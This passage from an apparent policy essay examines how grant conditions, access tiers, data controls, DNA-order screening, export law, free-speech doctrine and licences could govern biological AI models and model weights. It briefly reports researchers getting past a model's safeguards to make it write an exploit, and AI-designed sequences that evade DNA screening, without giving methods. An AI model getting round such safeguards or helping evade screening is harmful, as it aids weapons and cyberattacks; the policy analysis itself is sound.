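The policy restricts laboratory research but does not prohibit "purely computational" work, even if a researcher develops a model or uses one to design new forms of pathogens or toxins. The exception is work involving an "entity of concern", which is a country, institution or person that the government considers a security risk. If a project includes plans to make what the computer designed, the ordinary rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology, but this monitoring places no duty on developers.

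The protein-design laboratory has a federal grant, and the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so the laboratory's lead researcher would have to sign an attestation when applying for new funding. But if the project only trains a model and publishes the weights, the researcher can truthfully answer that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Nobody has to test whether the model can design toxins, and the policy places no condition on publishing the model.

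The answer changes if the laboratory makes some of its designs to test them. Making an ordinary enzyme would raise no problem. A plan to make a more harmful version of a known toxin could fit the definition, in which case the researcher would have to involve the review committee before applying.

The policy controls who takes part in research more tightly than who receives the results. The government would not fund the laboratory to train its model with an institute in a country of concern, but the policy does not clearly prevent the laboratory from posting the finished weights online, where that institute could download them.

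The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to prevent accidents, because a computer file cannot infect a technician or escape from a laboratory. It is harder to justify when the concern is deliberate misuse, since someone who downloads the weights can use them in a private laboratory that the policy only "encourages" to follow the rules.

Removing the exemption would not be enough, because the models would still need competent reviewers. The policy requires life-science experts on the university committees, and its list of expertise for the national review body includes cybersecurity and ethics but not machine learning. The body can add other fields, and it would need to add machine learning because a virologist may not know how easily someone could fine-tune a model for a different purpose.

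### Pathogens and files

Biosafety rules are easier to enforce because work with pathogens has practical constraints that do not apply to AI models. Growing a dangerous virus usually takes a suitable building, equipment, supplies and trained staff. An inspector can visit the building, and a regulator can order the laboratory to destroy its samples. The Reedley company had no grant or licence, but it was discovered because of a hose it used for water.

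Work on model weights leaves far fewer traces than work on pathogens, because a home computer is enough to modify a small model. Once weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Testing a sample can show whether it contains anthrax, but examining a weights file does not show as directly whether the model can design a toxin.

The rule that covers a whole institution is also weaker for AI. It works for pathogens because most biologists need their university's laboratory, so they have to follow its rules even on a privately funded project. But a doctoral student can take an AI model home, where the university is unlikely to notice a breach.

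A grant condition is therefore much better aimed at the laboratory's first release than at later copies or modifications. At that stage the funder knows who has the weights, the researchers want future grants, and no copy has reached the public. NIH could require a misuse assessment before publication for every biological model at a university it funds, just as its recombinant DNA rules already cover all such research at funded institutions. The condition would reach the protein-design laboratory, but not a hobbyist who later modifies its model.

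### Managed access to biological models

In early 2025 Epoch AI found safeguards in only about 3 per cent of 375 biological AI models, though many of these models do ordinary tasks and need none. A later review by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, two policy research groups, examined 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest category for potential misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open.

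Some private funders have agreed to ask about these risks before they award money. The Bio Funders Compact began in June 2024 with three signatories: the vaccine funder CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Its *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* describes a meeting in May 2025 at which funders discussed AI design tools and how to weigh a project's risks against its benefits.

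The compact can reach research that federal grants miss, but only if its funder chooses to join. The three founding members already specialised in preventing epidemics or biological attacks. The compact would matter more if large general research charities signed, or if researchers rejected by one funder could not apply to another.

NTI also published Carter and Butchello's proposal for deciding who may use a biological model. It sorts models into four levels according to how much they could help someone cause harm. Above the lowest level, more people may use the model through a service on the developer's servers than may download it:

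| Risk | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins will bind to each other | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
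| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on their variants | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

The last two columns differ because a developer who runs the model as a service keeps control of it. Companies already do something similar, though partly to protect their business. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

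The protein-design laboratory would probably place its model at the low or medium level. The level could rise if the model's designs were very unlike natural proteins or if laboratory tests showed that they worked. At the medium level, the laboratory would have to verify each person's identity before a download, for example by video call, and check that they belong to the scientific community. If 2,000 people applied and each check took 15 minutes, the checks would take one employee about three months. Running the model as a service instead might require fewer checks, but the laboratory would have to pay for the computers after its grant ended. Carter and Butchello sensibly recommend that funders provide free or cheap hosting.

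Strict checks could also exclude honest scientists at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in poorer countries. For this reason, several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria and human judgment. The proposal draws on interviews, six case studies and a workshop. Nobody has yet tested whether such checks reduce misuse.

### Controls on training data

Keeping the weights private achieves little if anyone can afford to train the same model. Suppose the laboratory publishes its code and data but not its weights, and the model has 650 million parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens of protein sequence. The compute formula introduced earlier gives:

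6 × (6.5 × 10^8) × 10^11 = 3.9 × 10^20 operations

At the price assumed throughout, a competent outsider with the data could build an equivalent model for about $540.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the data. Its Biosecurity Data Levels would sort pathogen data into five tiers by how much they could help a model acquire dangerous abilities, with stricter controls on the higher tiers. Most biological data would stay open. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compares the controls with those on sensitive health records and reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), two of the framework's authors trace the idea to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference.

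Controls on biological data would restore some of the advantages of laboratory biosafety. Learning which mutations help a virus spread, for example, requires laboratory experiments, which are often funded by grants. A funder could require the researchers to store the results securely before any model is trained on them. However, the controls would not protect data already on the open web, and they could slow research during an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data about a new pathogen. They would need a fast exception for emergencies.

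### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses a model to design a toxin still has to make it, which often means ordering DNA from a company. The company screens the order by comparing it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer if it finds a close match. Carter and Butchello report that companies often ask for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for a biosafety officer's signed approval.

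Screening can reach a pseudonymous hobbyist, because the parcel needs a delivery address. It works whether or not the customer has a grant, and regardless of which model produced the design. It also doesn't restrict computational research, so it appeals to people who want to keep models open.

However, an AI model can help a customer disguise a DNA order by designing a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Researchers at Microsoft tested whether AI tools could evade screening this way, and restricted access to some of their data and tools because these could help others do the same. A customer could also split an order between companies, choose one that does not screen, or buy a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA.

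In 2024 the White House tried to promote screening of DNA orders by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but unfunded buyers could still go elsewhere, and the executive order of May 2025 called for revising the requirement. In June 2026, Nextgov reports, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders. Such a law would bind the companies that sell DNA, so nobody would need to identify hobbyists in advance.

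## Export control: can governments restrict published research, code and weights?

Export controls, unlike grant conditions, bind people whether or not they take public money. Anyone in the United States needs a licence to send certain goods or information abroad, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover civilian items that also have military uses. The State Department has separate, stricter rules for weapons. Both sets of rules treat technical information as something a person can export, so in principle they could cover a paper, a program or model weights, but they exclude almost everything that people publish.

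### Deemed exports and the research exclusions

Information can count as exported without leaving the country. If a professor in Ohio gives controlled technical data to a graduate student from Iran, the EAR treat this as an export to Iran, called a "deemed export". As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the version a computer runs). Permanent residents do not count as foreign, so the rule mainly affects students and staff on temporary visas.

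Without exceptions, this would make ordinary research very difficult at a university with many foreign students. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) set the basic policy in 1985. The government would leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and would classify any it needed to keep secret. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

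The EAR contain two exclusions that follow this policy. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (15 CFR 734.7) excludes information once someone has made it public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". 15 CFR 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research even before publication, provided that the researchers intend to publish them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this second exclusion covers a large part of academic research and applies even if no journal accepts the paper.

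Researchers can lose the second exclusion by agreeing to certain contract terms. LBNL, a federal laboratory in California, warns its staff that the exclusion does not apply if a sponsor must approve publication or if the researchers have agreed to limit the team to certain nationalities. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* adds that the exclusion never covers controlled equipment or work with people and institutions the government has barred. Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research* says that a project that loses the exclusion may need training for everyone involved and a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the data and how the team will protect it.

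Research universities employ export-control officers to handle these rules. Since 2011, American employers sponsoring foreign workers for certain common visas have had to certify whether the worker will need a deemed-export licence, so universities must consider the question before a foreign researcher starts work. If universities were given AI safety obligations, the same officers could handle them, although most know more about contracts and shipping than about AI models.

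The exclusions work badly for a laboratory that wants to be careful with a model. A note in the research rule, which BIS publishes under the title *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, deals with researchers who decide to restrict their results. From then on, those results can be subject to the EAR. For the protein-design laboratory, this probably means the following:

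| What the laboratory does with its weights | Subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|
| Posts them for anyone to download | No |
| Keeps them private until the paper is ready, then posts them | No, if it always intended to publish them |
| Gives them only to scientists whose identity it has checked | Probably yes |
| Lets a sponsor decide whether to publish them | Probably yes |

Many items subject to the EAR can go to most countries without a licence. But the laboratory would still have to check each foreign recipient, and perhaps its own foreign students. The identity checks that Carter and Butchello recommend for risky biological models would therefore create legal work that the laboratory could avoid by posting the same file publicly. BIS could remove this incentive to publish openly by giving a standing permission to laboratories that restrict a model for safety reasons.

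### John Reece Roth

Academics occasionally go to prison for breaking these rules. One was John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. In the mid-2000s he worked with a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on a US Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma devices. The project came under the State Department's weapons rules, which also forbid unlicensed disclosure to foreigners inside the United States. Roth let two graduate assistants, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the project's data. In 2006 he took project files on a trip to China, although the university's export-control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

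A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting military data without a licence, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data were on the official list of military items. The appeals court ruled in 2011 that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. He entered prison in January 2012, aged 74.

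Roth was unusually easy to reach because his name was on the contract, his assistants were on the university's payroll, and the officer's warning helped show that he knew he was breaking the law. The research exclusion did not protect him because the Air Force work came with restrictions on who could see it. If he had done similar experiments on an ordinary grant and published them, he would probably have committed no crime. His case is a strong warning to academics who take on secret military work, but it is less relevant to the protein-design laboratory, which plans to publish its findings.

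### Daniel Bernstein and encryption

In the 1990s, the US State Department classed strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and he asked the department for permission to publish the source code and a paper describing the method. The department refused both requests (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

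Bernstein sued and won in the district court. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The panel rejected this argument because people read source code as well as run it. Its ruling did not cover object code.

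The decision has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts still used its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

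The controls had also become hard to enforce. They did not cover printed books, so in 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP printed about 6,000 pages of its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them back into computers. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the rules, let programmers post open-source encryption code online without a licence if they first e-mailed officials a copy or the web address. Published encryption code that did not meet this condition was still controlled in 2018 (Code of Federal Regulations, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, 2018). BIS dropped the e-mail requirement in 2021, except for code that uses non-standard encryption.

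The notification rule is probably the most useful precedent for unpaid developers. A volunteer who maintains a software library cannot afford a lawyer or spend six months applying for a licence, but can send one e-mail. A government could likewise ask people to notify it when they publish a model above some level of capability. It would need to set that level high, since officials could do little with 2,500 notices a day. Pseudonymous hobbyists could comply without revealing their names, so officials would learn which models existed but not always who made them. The encryption notification rule didn't slow the spread of encryption, which the government had largely stopped trying to do by 2000.

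### Ron Fouchier's paper

The Netherlands went further and required a licence for a scientific manuscript. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led one of the two studies that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In 2012 he planned to send the final paper to the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government held that this would export technology for making a dangerous pathogen, which needed a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier objected that this was censorship and at first spoke of sending the paper without permission, but he applied under protest in April. Officials granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

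Erasmus challenged the requirement in court anyway, because it feared that other researchers would face the same demand. The European rules exempt basic research, which they define as work without a specific practical aim. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that making the virus spread through the air was such an aim, so the exemption did not apply. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the exemption applied.

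American law would have treated the manuscript differently. NSDD-189 protects both basic and applied research, and the EAR treat unclassified work as published when its author sends it to a foreign editor intending it to be published. The other H5N1 study, from the University of Wisconsin, appeared in *Nature* without an export licence.

Officials could reach Fouchier because he had an employer, a reputation and a paper he wanted a leading journal to publish. They acted before publication, when a refusal could still have kept the details from most readers. A licence requirement would reach the protein-design laboratory at the same stage. It would do little against a hobbyist, who doesn't need a journal and can upload a model before any official knows it exists. Fouchier's licence came so quickly that the application itself probably made no one safer, though American advisers had already spent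 months arguing over the paper.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the first American export control specifically for model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. That much training would cost about $140 million at the price assumed earlier. The rule did not necessarily cover a model's source code or its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together.

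The rule also did not cover published weights. A company would have needed permission to send unpublished weights to many countries, but not to post the weights of an equally capable model online. The exemption hardly mattered to actors outside the frontier companies, because few of them could have reached the threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

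BIS could write a stricter rule, since the exclusion for published information already has exceptions. One covers the encryption code described above. Another, added in 2020, covers computer files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer or similar machine, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. Weights are similar to these files in that people use them mainly to make a machine do something.

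However, copies of these gun files have stayed in circulation despite a government order to take them down. In May 2013, the State Department ordered a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to remove its plans for a printed pistol. The group complied, but users had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in a couple of days.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two models whose weights had never left their developer's control. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only a few partners in cyber defence received Mythos. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

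According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationalities in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the letter.

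The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the directive kept customers from using Fable for something they could do just as well with Kimi K2.7, one of a Chinese family of open-weight models that would remain available whatever the government ordered an American company to do.

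The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, faster reports of misuse, and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same period.

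The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS did not already have it. The directive relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner, including civilians from allied countries such as Canada.

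The department might reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

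Mayer Brown warns that if BIS extends its reasoning, companies selling online security tools that find software flaws could also receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. The twelve-person startup fits that description. It may already need export advice, because the EAR control some software for breaking into networks. If it runs its tool on its own servers, it could obey such a letter within an hour by switching the tool off, but it could easily go bankrupt in the following three weeks.

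### Where controls can still work

A company can only switch off a model that it runs itself. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, there would probably have been thousands of copies it could not recall by the time the letter arrived three days later. The EAR would also not have covered the published weights. Export law therefore gives the government less power over developers who publish their weights than over those who keep control of their models.

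Some people would ban the most dangerous releases altogether. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that government safety reviews mean little unless models that fail them are banned, including open-weight models. The article quotes the usual objection, that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. This is a good objection to banning a model that is already public, but a weaker one to banning the release of a new model, because the developer may have the only copy until the first upload.

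In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) takes a position between these two. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The cases above suggest that one chokepoint is the moment before publication. Others are likely to be the advanced chips needed for large training runs, and the companies that rent out computing power or run models for customers.

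These points are useful mainly against large developers, since a hobbyist needs only a gaming computer. Export controls have the best chance of affecting hobbyists if they apply to larger developers, because hobbyists can modify only what those developers publish.

Chinese export controls might affect American hobbyists more than US controls would. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Alibaba has offices and staff in China, so it could hardly ignore such an order. If it stopped publishing new versions of Qwen, people who fine-tune Qwen would have to keep using the old versions or switch to another model. Uren also expected Washington to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. That list restricts what Americans may export to a company,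 so listing Alibaba would not by itself stop an American from downloading Qwen.

Agreement between countries would help, since a developer could otherwise publish from the country with the weakest rules. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, finds that existing international export-control standards are open to interpretation when applied to AI algorithms, training data and models.

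### Papers, source code and weights as speech

An American law that required permission before publishing would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Judges call this kind of rule a prior restraint, because it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and they rarely allow it. The strength of the protection depends on what the government tries to stop.

Papers have the most protection. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a scheme for classifying AI research would also be a prior restraint. The government would therefore have great difficulty stopping the protein-design laboratory from publishing its paper, even if it could stop the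 laboratory from releasing the model.

Source code has less protection because it also makes computers do things. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to rules aimed at what code does, which requires the government to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and to restrict no more speech than necessary. The DVD order passed this test. A volunteer's library for running models consists mostly of source code that other programmers read and improve, so its maintainer would have a good claim to at least this much protection.

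Whether weights are speech is still unsettled. Rozenshtein argues that they generally are not, because nobody uses them to communicate with another person. A programmer can read a few lines of source code and understand the idea, but even an expert learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, written out in compact notation at 5,000 characters to a page, would fill about 6.4 million pages, roughly a thousand times as many as the PGP books.

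Defenders of open weights might say that examining the weights is the best way to learn how the model works, but Rozenshtein argues that this does not make them speech. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Otherwise, robbing a bank would also count as speech about how to rob banks.

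In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein extend the argument to what models write. If ChatGPT says that Paul was the best Beatle and nobody at OpenAI thinks so, it is hard to see whose opinion this is. They accept that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein's example is someone who distributes weights to protest AI regulation. A hobbyist who publishes a model without refusals might well claim to be doing this, although a court could still uphold a restriction under intermediate scrutiny.

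*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that language models deserve much stronger protection. Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling reason for a law and tailor the law narrowly to it, and most laws fail this test. Paradis starts from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media in which the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expression. A language model's developer also chooses and weights a huge collection of other people's writing. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC, so the developer's choices affect what the model conveys.

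Paradis also argues that it doesn't matter that people cannot read weights directly, since they cannot read the pits on a CD either and the First Amendment still protects the music. But a CD player reproduces one performance that a musician recorded, while a model can produce endless texts that nobody wrote or chose, which weakens the comparison. Paradis concedes that models compress their data far more loosely than a CD does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes this decisive.

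*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) adds that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. A user could rely on this right without showing that the model or its developer was speaking. It might have helped the American customers who lost access to Fable in June. It helps less against restrictions on weights, since most people use models that companies run for them and never need the weights themselves.

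Rozenshtein has the better argument about what weights mostly do, but Paradis may be closer to how the current Supreme Court would reason about language models. Their disagreement matters less for the protein-design laboratory, because Paradis leaves protein models out of the argument and assumes they get only whatever protection scientific data get. A narrow rule on releasing dangerous biological models would therefore be easier to defend in court than a general rule on chatbots.

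### Licences with safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that because courts have not settled whether weights are speech, any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections from the start. The system would then be more likely to survive if judges later decided that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid a film, the government must go to court quickly and prove its case, and any restraint before the judge rules must be brief. Later cases added that the law must give officials clear standards, so that they cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion rejected the encryption rules largely because officials could delay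 an application indefinitely and applicants could not promptly get a judge to review a refusal.

The June 2026 directive would have failed the same test by a wide margin, because it took effect at once, cited no published standard and set no date for a decision. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a licensing system with real safeguards would probably need a new statute.

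These protections would place little burden on the government if it licensed only a few dozen large releases a year. A university laboratory with one of the few models that needed a licence could also apply, if the form were short. If the law covered every fine-tuned model, the court cases would become unmanageable, because refusing even 1 per cent of 2,500 uploads a day would lead to 25 new cases daily.

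## Licences: do an author's terms bind strangers?

The licence on a published program or model is the author's permission to copy it, unlike an export licence, which a government issues. The author can attach terms without waiting for a legislature, and these terms, like a platform's terms of service, apply across borders more easily than a statute does. But it is difficult to get people the author has never met to obey them.

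### How a licence creates a duty

Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence lets other people do these things on certain terms. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the permission, so their copying infringes the copyright and the author can sue. This is true even if they never read or accepted the licence, because without it they had no right to copy the program.

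A contract binds only the people who accepted it, and the usual remedy for a breach is compensation for financial loss, which an author who gives software away may not have suffered. Copyright is more useful to such an author because a court can order an infringer to stop. The author's ability to enforce a term therefore depends largely on whether a court treats it as a condition of the permission to copy or as a separate promise that only contract law enforces.

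### Model trains and televisions

The leading American ruling came from a dispute over software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen, a hobbyist, ran JMRI, a volunteer project whose free software is used to program the chips that control the trains. A company owned by Matthew Katzer copied some of the project's files into a commercial product. JMRI's licence required anyone who distributed a changed version to describe the changes and include the licence information. Katzer had done neither, according to Stanford CIS (2008), a research centre on internet law.

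The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused to order Katzer to stop. In August 2008 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed. According to JMRI's *Court Hearing* (2008), it ruled that the licence set valid conditions, that copying outside them was infringement, and that an injunction was a suitable remedy.

Jacobsen still had to litigate for another 18 months. The trial court again refused a preliminary injunction, this time because Jacobsen had not shown specific harm. Katzer settled in February 2010, paying $100,000 and accepting a permanent ban on using the project's software (JMRI's *Settlement Agreement* (2010)). By then the case had lasted almost four years and produced more than 400 court filings. The proposed *Dismissal Order* (2010) was "without costs or fees", so Katzer did not have to pay Jacobsen's lawyers on top of the settlement.

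The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software, is trying to establish that people who are not authors can also enforce licences this way. It is suing the television maker Vizio, whose sets run on Linux. The main Linux licence, version 2 of the General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes the program to supply its source code or a written offer to supply it. According to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad*, a Conservancy employee bought a set in 2018 and found no source code with it. Vizio later sent six versions of the code, but the Conservancy's complaint alleges that none would fully compile into a working program. Vizio stopped replying in 2020, and the Conservancy sued in October 2021.

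The Conservancy is suing as a customer. It argues that the GPL is a contract meant to benefit people who buy the device, and that they can enforce it as "third-party beneficiaries". Vizio replied that only copyright holders can. In December 2023 Judge Sandy Leal let the case continue, holding that copyright law did not block the contract claim, as DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports.

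Later rulings have been mixed. On 4 December 2025 the judge tentatively ruled that Vizio had a duty to provide the source code (Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025)). In the same ruling, the judge tentatively rejected the third-party-beneficiary argument, mainly on procedural grounds. Later that month the judge held that the GPL does not oblige Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software while keeping the television working, something the Conservancy says it never asked for.

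The trial was due to start in January 2026, but the court postponed it because an older case needed more time (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). PPC Land gave a new date of 10 August. In early December, the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", and no verdict seems to have been reported. More than eight years after the Conservancy's first letter, it is still unsettled whether a customer can enforce the GPL in California.

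This kind of enforcement is expensive. In the summer of 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy raised over $250,000 from donors, partly to hire a litigation lawyer, in a campaign about another company's 3D printers. Jacobsen and the Conservancy could at least find their opponents easily, because Katzer and Vizio sold products under their own names. Anyone could examine a copy for missing notices or source code.

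### Licences that forbid harm

Some programmers have tried to prevent harm through licences. In 2002 Douglas Crockford released code for the JSON data format on the condition that people use it for good and not evil. Crockford says that IBM's lawyers asked for an exception and he granted it. The Hippocratic License of 2019 is more specific and forbids uses that violate human rights.

Neither fits the usual meaning of open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out licences that discriminate against a field of activity, even a harmful one. The rule is practical, since a large program may combine hundreds of components by different authors, and a company could hardly use it if each author forbade different purposes. The volunteer who maintains the library for running models could add such restrictions, but many companies and Linux distributions would then drop the library.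 In 2018 a maintainer of Lerna, a popular programming tool, changed its licence to exclude companies that worked with US immigration enforcement. Another maintainer reversed the change within days.

AI developers have been more willing to restrict use. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, let people copy and modify a model but forbid listed uses, and typically require anyone who passes it on to include the same restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compared several of these licences and identified 22 kinds of clause. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly every clause simply prohibited a use.

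RAILs spread quickly after the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion chose one in 2022. Gorwa and Veale report that 0.54 per cent of model repositories on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, the best-known type, in September of that year. By January 2024, RAILs accounted for 24 per cent of the 174,163 repositories that had any licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) later put their share at 12.1 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for ordinary open-source licences. The three percentages may not be shares of the same total, but the share of RAILs has probably fallen since early 2024.

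Large companies usually write their own terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable-use policy that forbids uses such as building weapons or writing malicious code. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attaches use restrictions to some of its models. Google publishes a separate policy for its Gemma models and links to it from the models' pages.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Only 106 mentioned an acceptable-use policy, while 307 had permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use. Qwen accounted for 96 of the 500. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' pages and licences do not mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence grants broad rights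 to use and modify the model, and its complete list of conditions for passing the model on includes none about harmful use. Qwen, the most popular model family for fine-tuning, therefore has hardly any use restrictions that an author could enforce.

### Why use restrictions are weaker

Even a restriction written into the licence may not be enforceable under copyright law. The terms of the online game *World of Warcraft* forbade players to use a program to play for them. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that players who did so had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because the ban did not concern copying or distributing the game. A ban on using an image model to undress people looks more like the game's ban than like Jacobsen's demand for proper notices. An author can partly get round this problem by stating that the permission to copy ends when someone breaks a use restriction.

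The more basic uncertainty is whether copyright protects weights at all. American copyright requires a human author, and training sets the weights automatically. Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to protect weights than source code, though they note there is no settled precedent. A developer could argue that people chose the data and designed the training, but this may not persuade a court, because those people did not choose the values of the weights themselves.

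If copyright does not protect the weights, the author has to rely on contract, and the terms probably stop binding people as soon as one user passes the file to another:

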